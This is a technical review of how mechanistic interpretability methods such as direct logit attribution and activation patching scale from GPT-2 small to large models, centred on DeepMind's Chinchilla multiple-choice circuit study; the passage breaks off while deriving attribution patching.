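# Scaling mechanistic interpretability methods from small transformers to large language models

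## Transformers, circuits and what it means for a method to scale

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its outputs are good, but nobody writes down the procedure those numbers carry out. Researchers try to recover that procedure, a bit like a programmer reconstructing source code from a compiled program. Most of their work concerns language models, which predict the next piece of a text from the text so far.

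Researchers developed the main methods of mechanistic interpretability between about 2020 and 2022 on small models, including toy networks with one or two layers and GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. Large language models have tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Some of the methods run on them almost unchanged and some need approximations, but a method that runs can still give an answer that is wrong or explains very little.

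### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are decoder-only transformers. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that the model's layers update in sequence. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it to the stream, so a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

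A layer has two blocks. The attention block contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

The head compares the query at the current position with the key at every position up to and including it, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the values with those weights:

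$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad a_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query vector, softmax converts a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one, and $W_O$ converts the result back to the width of the residual stream. Much later work relies on two observations about these formulas from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). First, queries and keys determine where the head attends, while values and $W_O$ determine what it copies, so one can study the two separately. Second, although real code usually computes all the heads of a layer in one large matrix multiplication, the result is exactly the sum of what each head would add on its own, so it makes sense to give a single head a score.

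The other block is the MLP, which processes one position at a time:

$$m_i = g(x_i W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}$$

The function $g$ acts on each entry separately, and the resulting entries are the neurons' activations. Each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector (its row of $W_{\text{out}}$), so the MLP's output is a sum with one term per neuron.

Current models usually encode word order by rotating the queries and keys instead of adding a position vector at the start, and many add a gating matrix to the MLP (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). Neither change affects the additive structure of the residual stream.

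After the last layer, the model normalises the stream at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives one logit, a raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

### Logits as a sum, and direct logit attribution

Since every component only ever adds to the stream, one can take the final vector apart again. Large models mostly use a normalisation that divides the vector by its root mean square, $r$. (It also multiplies by a learned gain, which analysts fold into $W_U$.) At the last position this gives

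$$\text{logits} = \frac{1}{r}\Big(e + \sum_{\ell}\Big[\, m_\ell + \sum_{h} a_{\ell,h} \Big]\Big) W_U$$

where $e$ is the embedding of the last token, $m_\ell$ the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$, and $a_{\ell,h}$ the output of head $h$ in that layer.

However, $r$ depends on everything inside the brackets. If every component doubled its output, $r$ would double too and the logits would not change. Analysts therefore hold $r$ at the value it had on the actual run, which makes the sum exact. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, checked how much holding $r$ fixed matters in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Replacing any one component's output changed $r$ only slightly, because the last few layers contribute most of it. They warn that the approximation may break down when the components in those last layers are set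 to zero. GPT-2's older normalisation also subtracts the mean, but that step is a fixed linear operation and can be folded into the neighbouring weights.

Direct logit attribution scores a component by its own term in the sum. For a component with output $c$ and a vocabulary token $w$,

$$\mathrm{DLA}_w(c) = \frac{1}{r}\; c \cdot W_U[w]$$

with $W_U[w]$ the column of the unembedding matrix that belongs to $w$. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute meaning. Researchers usually score the difference between a right answer $w$ and a wrong answer $o$ instead, which means replacing $W_U[w]$ by $W_U[w] - W_U[o]$. One run of the model yields the scores of all components at once, and this makes the method very cheap. What it leaves out is any influence that a component has by way of later components.

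### Activation patching, and an example where the two disagree

Activation patching measures influence by intervention. It needs a matched pair of prompts that differ only in the detail under study. Take "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" as the clean prompt, where the right continuation is "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt, where the right continuation is "John". The experimenter

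1. runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores its activations;
2. runs it on the clean prompt, but overwrites the output of one component with the stored value;
3. lets all later components recompute from the altered stream, and records how far the logit difference has moved;
4. repeats this for every component of interest.

Write $x$ for the clean prompt, $\tilde{x}$ for the corrupted one, and $D$ for the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The total effect of a component $c$ is

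$$\mathrm{TE}(c) = D\big(x \mid c(x) \leftarrow c(\tilde{x})\big) - D(x)$$

The direct effect is the change in $D$ when the replaced value goes straight to the output and every other component keeps its clean value. With $r$ fixed this is just the difference between two direct logit attributions:

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = \frac{1}{r}\,\big(c(\tilde{x}) - c(x)\big)\cdot\big(W_U[w] - W_U[o]\big)$$

A made-up model small enough to compute by hand shows how the two come apart. Let its residual stream have three entries, all zero to begin with. The unembedding matrix takes the first entry as the logit for "Mary" and the second as the logit for "John", and ignores the third. (There is no normalisation.) Three components act at the last position, in this order:

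- Head B puts a flag in the third entry: +1 if "John" is the repeated name, −1 if "Mary" is.
- Head A uses the flag in its query, attends to the name that occurs only once, and adds 4 to that name's entry.
- MLP M subtracts half of whatever stands in the first two entries.

On the clean prompt the stream ends as (2, 0, 1), so $D$ is 2. On the corrupted prompt it ends as (0, 2, −1), and $D$ is −2.

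| Component | Direct logit attribution on the clean prompt | Direct effect of patching | Total effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head B | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Head A | +4 | −8 | −4 |
| MLP M | −2 | +4 | +4 |

Head A's corrupted output adds 4 to "John" instead of "Mary". If M keeps its clean value, it still subtracts 2 from "Mary", so the logits are −2 for "Mary" and 4 for "John", and $D$ falls from 2 to −6. If M recomputes, it subtracts 2 from "John" instead, and $D$ falls only to −2. Head B has no direct effect, yet swapping its flag reverses the model's answer. Someone who relied on direct logit attribution would therefore miss B and overrate A. When $r$ is fixed, the direct effects must add up to the full difference between the two prompts (here −8 + 4 = −4), but the total effects need not.

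Real models contain versions of all this. Lieberum and colleagues found a head like B in Chinchilla. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) uses the toy equation $y = x + f(x,u)$, where $u$ is the input and $x$ copies it, to describe an extreme case of what M does. If $f = -x$, a later component erases $x$ completely, so the total effect of $x$ on $y$ is zero even though $x$ feeds $y$ directly. The total effect is also zero if $f$ is normally zero but supplies the missing value when $x is altered, because the model then repairs the damage. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents erasure in a four-layer transformer, where it makes direct logit attribution misleading, and recommends also using activation patching and averaging over prompts with different correct answers.

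The results of activation patching depend on the direction of patching, the corrupted prompt and the metric. The method described above, noising, patches corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether a component is necessary. Denoising patches clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two can identify different components. If the output needs two components, denoising either one alone does nothing because the other is still corrupted, while noising detects both. If either component is enough, noising one alone has no effect. The corrupted prompt also determines which components the experiment can detect. Swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the components that handle the person, but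 misses those that register that the answer should be a country. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that the choice of metric and corruption method could change which parts of a model seemed important.

### Two words with several meanings

Several quite different procedures are called "attribution". Direct logit attribution is the multiplication by the unembedding matrix defined above. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching for every component at once; despite its name, it relates more to total effects than to direct ones. Input attribution scores the tokens of the prompt, for instance by deleting a word and measuring how much the probability of the answer drops. It can show that the word "John" mattered, but not which head used it. *Towards Unified Attribution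 in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds data attribution, which traces behaviour back to training examples, and argues that all these families share core techniques. Their scores still measure different things and are not interchangeable.

"Projection" has the same problem. Vocabulary projection multiplies an internal state by the unembedding matrix and reads the result as a ranking of words; the logit lens, which does this to the residual stream between layers, is the simplest form. Projection onto a subspace keeps only the part of a vector that lies along a few chosen directions. If the rows of a matrix $U$ are those directions (at right angles and of length one), the projection of $c$ is $c\,U^\top U$. The outcome is still an internal vector and not a list of words. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based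 Language Models*, give the formula for using it in patching:

$$c_{\text{new}} = c(x) - c(x)\,U^\top U + c(\tilde{x})\,U^\top U$$

This swaps one piece of information inside an activation and leaves the rest alone.

### What the methods achieved on small models

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose carries out one behaviour. Elhage and colleagues found the best-known example in a two-layer transformer with attention heads and no MLPs. If "urs" followed "D" earlier in the text and "D" has just appeared again, the model predicts "urs". This takes two heads. A head in the first layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "urs" now contains information about "D". A head in the second layer, called the induction head, computes its keys from this information. The query from the current "D" matches the key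 at "urs", so the head attends there and copies that token. The researchers then tested the model on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics could not help, and the heads still attended in the way described.

They had left out MLPs because they had made little progress in understanding them, and they acknowledged that MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. A follow-up, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), studied what induction heads contribute to a model's use of its context. Its evidence is causal and strong for small attention-only models, but only correlational for larger models with MLPs.

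Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, a task they call indirect object identification. Across 100,000 examples, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They worked backwards from the logits, patching only the direct route from each head to a chosen target, and identified 26 heads in seven classes. In the main part of this circuit, some heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Others pass this information to the queries of a last group, the name movers, which then avoid attending to the repeated name and copy the other one.

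The circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference when the researchers replaced every other head's output with its average. This measure, called faithfulness, turned out to be a weak test. When the researchers disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads that are normally inactive in this role took over. Yet a cruder circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer came closer to the full model's logit difference than the 26-head circuit did (a gap of 0.1, against 0.46). The researchers therefore added a test of completeness, which checks whether the circuit and the full model deteriorate similarly when the same heads are removed from both. The two deteriorated similarly when the heads were chosen at random, but when a search chose heads to make them differ, the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the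 effect the circuit was meant to explain.

The task is still used as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it for a new audit of GPT-2 small because the answer is a single token, the template varies in controlled ways, and there is earlier circuit work to compare with. How much of this helps with a larger model depends on universality, the extent to which different models form similar circuits, which Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) discuss in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*. If models don't form similar circuits, each one needs its own investigation. In an early look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found only partial similarity. A small set of heads again drove the output directly, but not all of them attended to the two names.

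### Four ways in which a problem can grow

The most obvious difference between small and large models is the number of components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and Chinchilla has 5,120. Llama 3.1 405B has 16,128, arranged in 126 layers of 128 heads, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026).

| Model | Parameters | Layers × heads per layer | Heads | Pairs of an earlier-layer and a later-layer head |
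|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 12 × 12 | 144 | 9,504 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 80 × 64 | 5,120 | 12.9 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 126 × 128 | 16,128 | 129 million |

The last column matters for finding which heads feed which, since the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of heads. Neurons far outnumber heads, with about 6.7 million in Llama 3.1 405B. Its heads are also less separate than those of GPT-2, because each group of 16 shares one set of keys and values. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that exact interventions need one forward pass (one run of the model) per component. Patching every head of Llama 3.1 405B on a single prompt therefore takes 112 times as many passes as on GPT-2 small. The computation per pass rises roughly with the parameter count, which is about 3,500 times larger, so patching every head takes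 about 390,000 times as much computation in total. Direct logit attribution avoids most of this increase because it still needs only one pass.

A method may also have to scale to longer prompts. Wang and colleagues treated each head at each token position as a separate node, which is manageable for a sentence of a dozen or so words. Llama 3.1 accepts about 128,000 tokens, which would produce some two billion such nodes. Each head's attention weights form a square table with a row and a column for every token, so the number of weights grows with the square of the prompt length. Patching position by position also requires the clean and corrupted prompts to line up token for token, which is easy to arrange in a template but hard in a long natural document.

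A method must also scale to more numerous and varied prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda state explicitly that a patching result supports claims only about the prompts used to produce it. They recommend narrow sets of prompts for exploring and broad ones for confirming a circuit. The indirect-object sentences came from 15 templates. A claim about how a model handles names in general would need far more, and the compute required for patching grows with the number of prompts.

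The remaining axis is how constrained the behaviour is, which has little to do with computing power. All the formulas above assume a right token $w$ and a wrong token $o$. A multiple-choice question has both, as does the sentence about Mary and John. A request for a summary or for medical advice has many acceptable answers, each hundreds of tokens long, and often no natural corrupted version to compare it with. The Chinchilla study scaled far in model size but examined only single-letter answers.

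### Running, finding and explaining

The claim that a method scales can mean any of three things. The first is that the method runs, meaning that the model fits in memory, the software can access its activations, and the job finishes with a reasonable amount of compute. The second is that the method finds the components the model actually uses for the behaviour. Testing this requires further experiments, such as disabling all the other components or comparing a fast estimate with exact patching on a sample. In the case of the indirect-object circuit, a plausible set of heads passed one such test and failed a harder one. The third and most demanding claim is that the method explains what the components do well enough to predict their behaviour on prompts not used in the analysis.

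In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) similarly divide the work into decomposing a network, describing the role of each part, and validating the descriptions. They also doubt that heads and neurons are the right parts to study, because a single head or neuron often responds to several unrelated things. If they are the wrong parts, researchers could identify exactly the heads that matter and still be unable to describe any of them briefly and accurately. Something like this happened with Chinchilla, where the methods located a small set of important components, but the account of what those components compute held up only in part.

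## Multiple-choice answering in a 70-billion-parameter model

In their July 2023 study of Chinchilla, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know whether circuit analysis would work on a model about 600 times larger than GPT-2 small. They also wanted to find out what the important components compute, in addition to identifying them.

The researchers chose multiple-choice questions because the answer is a single token and every prompt has the same layout. The task also includes a step that is more like an algorithm than a fact, since the model has to find and output the letter that matches its chosen answer. The questions came from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of roughly 16,000 exam questions on subjects from high school biology to professional accounting. Each prompt had an introductory sentence, the question, four options on separate lines marked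 (A) to (D), and finally "Answer: (". The researchers added the open bracket because the model would otherwise have spread its prediction over several nearly identical tokens for the same letter.

Three sizes of Chinchilla, with five solved examples in the prompt, got these scores:

| Parameters | Accuracy when choosing a letter | Accuracy when scored on the text of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
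| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing gives 25% accuracy. The 7B model evidently had some of the relevant knowledge but couldn't use it to choose the correct letter. A synthetic test that requires no knowledge, only finding which of four options matches a given word, supported this explanation. Only the 70B model beat chance on it. The two smaller models spread their probability evenly over A, B, C and D, so they had learned to answer with one of those letters but not how to pick the correct one.

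Answering multiple-choice questions does not require a very large model. Lieberum's team suspected that such questions were simply rare in Chinchilla's training data, and later models support this. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* that Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters answers them well above chance. They also tested training checkpoints of Olmo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on a task that only requires matching a colour to its letter. Accuracy rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps.

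The DeepMind team studied only how Chinchilla gets from an answer to its letter, and left how it retrieves the facts for later work. They restricted the analysis to six MMLU topics on which the model does particularly well.

### From 5,200 components to 45

The researchers first applied direct logit attribution to all of Chinchilla's heads and its 80 MLPs at the final token, with no solved examples in the prompt. Since there are three wrong letters rather than one, they compared the right letter $w$ with the average of all four:

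$$\Delta(c) = \mathrm{DLA}_w(c) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{v \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \mathrm{DLA}_v(c)$$

A component that adds 3 to the right letter and 1 to each of the others scores 1.5. One that adds 2 to all four letters scores zero, even if it helps the model answer with a letter rather than some other token. The researchers noticed several components like this while exploring, but their choice of baseline excludes them from the results.

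Averaged over 128 prompts, a few components had fairly large direct effects and thousands had tiny ones. The top 45 (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effect. This sum excludes components that consistently push against the right answer, so the 80% is not a share of the net effect.

The team then applied activation patching to only those 45 components, a list that could not include heads that act only through other heads. The study of GPT-2 small had used matched pairs of prompts, but here the team drew two unrelated questions with different correct letters. They inserted a component's output from the second question into a run on the first, and measured how far the logits moved towards the second question's letter. Unrelated questions can be used because every prompt ends with the same tokens and the team patched only the last position.

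The total effects matched the direct effects only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation. Possible explanations are that later layers weaken logits that are too strong, that mixing activations from two unrelated questions has side effects, or that holding the normalisation factor $r$ fixed distorted the direct scores. Head 18 in layer 24 (L24 H18) showed the opposite pattern, with a small direct effect and a very large total effect.

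Splitting the results by letter made them more confusing. When B was the right answer, almost all of the 45 components had a negative total effect, so patching them in made B less likely relative to the other letters. Lieberum and colleagues don't know why, though they suspect that other components compensate for the patch. The total effect of a single component also varied a lot between prompts. L30 H26, for example, had a median total effect of zero but a sizeable effect on some questions. A component with a large direct effect and no total effect is a likely false positive. The team would normally have removed such components from the list, but decided that the results were too noisy to do so.

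Patching all 45 components together worked much better, recovering most of the model's accuracy and loss (the negative log probability of the right letter). But these components write directly to the logits, so patching in their outputs more or less copies over the finished answer. The experiment is good evidence that the other 5,155 components contribute little at the last step, but it doesn't show how the 45 compute the letter.

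### Four kinds of head

To see what the 32 heads were doing, the researchers looked at where each one attends from the final token. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, because a head that attends strongly to a near-zero value copies almost nothing. Most of the heads fell into four groups, without sharp boundaries:

- Correct-letter heads attend to the letter of the right option and raise its logit. The head with the largest direct effect of all, L40 H62, is one of these.
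- Uniform heads attend about equally to all four letters.
- Single-letter heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, whichever option is right.
- Amplification heads come late in the network and attend to the last few tokens. The researchers guessed from this that they strengthen information already present there.

A single-letter head that always attends to "A" cannot solve the task alone, because the position of "A" contains no information about the options, which all come after it. Several such heads together might solve it. Most of the 13 MLPs were similarly specialised. They strongly promoted one or two letters when those were correct, but helped little or even did harm when another letter was correct. Chinchilla's apparently general skill therefore rests partly on general components and partly on letter-specific ones.

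The correct-letter heads look like the general part, but their attention pattern was a surprise. One might expect the model to copy each letter to the end of its option's text, so that a later head could attend to the right text and pick up the letter there. An induction head works in roughly this way. But these heads attend to the letters themselves. Each letter precedes its option, and information in a transformer flows only forwards, so the position of "B" cannot contain anything about the text of option B. The information about which option is right must therefore reach the head mainly through its query, at the final token. (There is a loophole. The letter C comes after options A and B, so its position could record that neither of them was right. L30 H45 may use something of this sort.)

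To find the components that shape these queries, the researchers patched only the path from each earlier component to the correct-letter heads and measured how much attention shifted to the correct letter. L24 H18 had the strongest and most consistent influence, which explains its large total effect. It attends to the last tokens of the correct option's text, as do L19 H51 and L26 H20, and the researchers named these three heads content gatherers. They sometimes divide their attention between two options, perhaps because the model is uncertain. Three more heads that influence the queries attend to the last two tokens of the prompt and may remove noise from the signal.

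The correct-letter heads' values come instead from MLPs, mostly after layer 15, which build up each letter's identity at that letter's own position, whether or not its option is right. Different heads rely on somewhat different sets of MLPs.

In the resulting account, content gatherers copy information about the correct option to the final token, and correct-letter heads use it to find the matching letter and copy that letter to the output. The team had not tested every step and could not explain how a content gatherer identifies the correct option. They speculated that it uses a compressed version of the question as its query and compares this with a summary of each option.

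### What the correct-letter heads match on

To find out what a correct-letter head's query has in common with its key at the right letter, Lieberum and colleagues collected these vectors from 1,024 prompts, with one query and four keys per prompt for each head. They split each vector into its average over the dataset and a remainder:

$$q = \bar q + q', \qquad k = \bar k + k'$$

The score then has four parts:

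$$q \cdot k = \bar q \cdot \bar k + q' \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot k' + q' \cdot k'$$

The first two parts are the same for all four letters in a prompt, so they cannot favour any of them. The third contained no useful information in the data, though it could have favoured the right letter if the keys themselves had marked the right option. Only the last part distinguished the right letter.

The researchers therefore stacked all the centred queries and keys of a head as rows of a matrix $M$ and applied singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much of the variation they account for:

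$$M = U \Sigma V^\top, \qquad q' \approx q'\, V_3 V_3^\top, \qquad k' \approx k'\, V_3 V_3^\top$$

Here $V_3$ contains the first three columns of $V$, which captured about 65–80% of the variation. To check whether the rest mattered, the team computed attention patterns from the three-dimensional vectors and patched them in at the final token. These patterns worked as well as those computed from the full vectors, so the discarded variation didn't matter for ordinary MMLU questions.

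The keys of L40 H62 form four tight clusters when plotted in three dimensions, one per letter, at the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries point towards the corner of the right letter but are more scattered, which may again reflect uncertainty. Four cluster centres that average to zero always fit in three dimensions, and four labels that all differ from one another to about the same degree will form a tetrahedron whatever feature lies behind them. So the geometry alone doesn't show whether a corner stands for "the second item", "the item labelled B" or some mixture.

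### Changing the labels

The team's first guess was that the three dimensions encode "Nth item in a list". If so, the labels should hardly matter. They kept the directions found with A to D and applied them to altered prompts:

| Change to the prompt | Result with three-dimensional queries and keys |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons between options instead of line breaks | No significant difference |
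| No introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capitals as labels, such as O, E, B, P | Recovers only a third to a half of the loss |
| Numbers 1 to 4 as labels | The heads seem to contribute nothing, and the model itself does badly |

A feature tied only to the letters A to D should have failed completely on random capitals, while one tied only to list position should have kept working. The directions of the vectors help explain the partial success. With altered labels, the keys of L40 H62 pointed in nearly the same directions as before, and its queries usually had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the original clusters. But both the keys and the queries were shorter, which made their dot products smaller and the head's attention less sharply focused on one label. The subspace therefore seems to encode both something general about order in a list and something specific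 to the familiar letters.

The test with numbers is weaker than it appears, because the team had to change the prompt's format and ending to get separate number tokens, and Chinchilla performed poorly even before any patching. An informal check suggested that the values at the number tokens were intact but that the heads hardly attended to them.

The heads are unlikely to work mainly by matching absolute positions in the text, because the two questions in each patching experiment had different lengths and their letters appeared at different positions.

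The mixture may come from the training data. A commenter on Lieberum and colleagues' forum post announcing the work pointed out that training wouldn't teach a model to distinguish "look for B" from "look for the second option" if the second option is always labeled B. Another reply suggested that a model might as well use both at once, along with cues like "two wrong answers came before this one".

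*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports similar evidence from Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. The study identifies four "copy" heads that rank among the ten most selective for every set of labels tested, although their attention still changes with the labels.

The DeepMind team had hoped to describe each head as a short program that numbers the items, looks up the right number and copies the label found there. They wrote one, but regard its variable names as only approximately correct. It gives no reliable prediction for a list labelled 1, 2, C, D. For detailed questions, they recommend staying with the linear algebra, and better ways of dividing up that algebra may help. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for splitting the space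 shared by queries and keys into several low-dimensional parts that people can interpret.

### Gaps and cost

The researchers did not study factual knowledge or the neurons inside the 13 MLPs. They treated each MLP as a single component, so their results don't show how many of its neurons were active or what they did. They analyzed the earlier part of the circuit only preliminarily. They found largely the same components on their synthetic questions, but did not examine what those components do in ordinary text, where they may have quite different roles.

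In the announcement by Lieberum and colleagues, team member Neel Nanda said informally that nothing fundamental broke at scale, but the infrastructure was painful and the manual analysis took many months. Nanda also guessed that features are messy in models of every size, and became slightly more optimistic about working on small models, where experiments are much faster.

### How other models choose a letter

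In 2023, it was unclear whether other models used the same mechanism, and outsiders could not examine Chinchilla because it was not public. Researchers have since studied many open models, but most of the detailed causal work has been on models with fewer than about 12 billion parameters.

Wiegreffe and colleagues found a pattern broadly similar to Chinchilla's when they patched the final token's internal state, layer by layer, in versions of Olmo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. One to three middle layers determined the answer in each model, and the effect came from attention rather than MLPs. In Olmo 7B Instruct, a single head in layer 24 produced this effect. In the layers after that, between one and four of the 32 heads raised the chosen letter's logit. Unlike Chinchilla's MLPs, Olmo's raised the logits of all the letters about equally.

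Their test with unusual letters is also relevant to the "Nth item" idea. Given options labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen first assigned some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the right label only in a later layer (layer 29 in Olmo). The researchers suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the right option and layer 29 the label at that position. If so, Chinchilla's correct-letter heads would combine position and label, which Olmo handles separately.

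The important heads are less consistent in where they attend. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, examined 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found middle-layer heads that attend to the line break after the correct option, much as content gatherers attend to the end of its text. They scored each option by the dot product of the final token's query and the key at the line break after that option, then chose the option with the highest score. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, the best head in Llama 3.1 70B got 85.2% right, compared with 69.5% for the model's own answers. They selected the head using a small set of questions with known answers, and gave the model no solved examples to show it the format. On MMLU the advantage was only three percentage points, and in Llama 3 70B the head did slightly worse than the model.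 Disabling all such heads in Llama 3.1 8B reduced its accuracy to near chance.

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) explained how such heads work in four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They gave each model questions it could answer, then added a persuasive passage that made it switch to a wrong option. A few "decision heads" accounted for most of the switch. In Llama 3 8B, the strongest was L17 H24, which attends mainly to the line breaks after the options. Its outputs form a tetrahedron that describes what the head copies, whereas the tetrahedron in Chinchilla describes how queries and keys match.

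In one version of the experiment, the passage described the wrong answer without naming it. Restoring the head's original output recovered 67% of the lost probability of the right answer. Restoring only its original attention over the list of options recovered 62%, so persuasion works mostly by changing where the head attends. The head also has a role outside persuasion. When new evidence in a prompt justified a different answer, patching L17 H24 alone produced that answer in 44.6% of cases, compared with 6% for the best head in Qwen3 4B.

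Sun and colleagues consider their decision heads closer to content gatherers than to correct-letter heads. In Chinchilla, however, content gatherers supply a query that another head uses to find the letter. In these four models, the line break already contains a code for which option it belongs to, and the decision head only has to copy it. The DeepMind team had expected a similar mechanism in Chinchilla's output heads but ruled it out. Some models may use both mechanisms. The forum post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* repeats the Chinchilla method on Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters and reports some heads that attend to the right letter and others that attend to the line break after the right option.

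The order of events is clearer. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained linear classifiers on the internal states of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. Right after the last option, a classifier could already predict which option the model would choose. When they shuffled the labels, that classifier still identified the chosen option's position but not its new letter, which became readable only near the end of the prompt. This fits the order seen in Chinchilla, with content first and letter second. However, the model may not use the early signal, since patching the chosen option's identity right after the options had almost no effect on the answer. Patching it at the final open bracket changed the answer decisively.

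### How the right option gets its mark

None of this explains how a head distinguishes the right option from the others. The model may mark each option as correct or incorrect as it reads it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found evidence for this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it when World War II ended and broke down the attention scores into contributions from learned features, which are directions in the model's activations with a recognisable meaning. The relevant heads attended to the option 1945 because a "correct answer" feature was active on its tokens. They confirmed this by weakening the feature there and adding it to a wrong option. They could not trace how the feature arose, because the part of the activations that their method fails to reconstruct hid the inputs from earlier tokens.

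Wong and colleagues got a similar result from a different intervention. They swapped the labels of two options, then exchanged only the strength of a "this option is correct" direction at the line breaks after those options. This reversed 87% of the drop in the original answer's logit in Llama and 45% in Qwen.

Such a mark can't be the whole mechanism, because when a prompt gives the options before the question, the model can't tell which option is right as it reads them. *Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* tested this order with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on easy science questions. Accuracy dropped only from 98.6% to 91.8%, and nearly the same heads had the largest direct effects in both orders. If a head compares the question with the options only at the final token, as the DeepMind team speculated about content gatherers, the order would make little difference. But the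 same heads could also respond to a "correct" mark when there is one and to something else when there isn't, and the paper acknowledges that a ranking by direct effect cannot separate these possibilities.

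## Estimating causal effects with gradients

Exact activation patching runs the model once per component, so the compute it needs depends on how finely researchers divide the model. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) treat each neuron at each token position as a separate component and count 2.7 billion of them in Chinchilla for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter and token, so one pass on this prompt takes

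$$2 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times 1{,}024 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{14}$$

operations, and 2.7 billion passes take about $3.9 \times 10^{23}$. Training takes about six operations per parameter and token. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$. Patching every neuron for a single pair of prompts would therefore cost about two thirds as much as training the model.

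Rerunning only part of the model for each patch lowers this figure. A patched neuron can't affect earlier layers or earlier token positions, so the experimenter can store and reuse those results. If neurons are spread evenly over layers and positions, this saves about three quarters of the work and leaves $10^{23}$ operations, which would take nearly eight years on a GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. Each additional pair of prompts requires the same amount of computation.

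Patching each of Chinchilla's 5,120 heads at all positions at once takes about half an hour on the same GPU, even with a full forward pass for each head. Patching every head at every position separately takes about three weeks. An approximation is therefore needed much more for neurons, connections between components and large sets of prompts than for a sweep over heads alone.

### A linear estimate

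Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in an online article, replaces all these runs with one linear estimate. Hold the prompt fixed and regard the logit difference $D$ as a function of a single component's output $c$. For a small change in $c$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$D\big(x \mid c \leftarrow c(\tilde{x})\big) \approx D(x) + \big(c(\tilde{x}) - c(x)\big)\cdot \frac{\partial D}{\partial c}\bigg|_{c = c(x)}$$

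and the last term is the estimate of the total effect:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{TE}}(c) = \big(c(\tilde{x}) - c(x)\big)\cdot \frac{\partial D}{\partial c}\bigg|_{c = c(x)}$$

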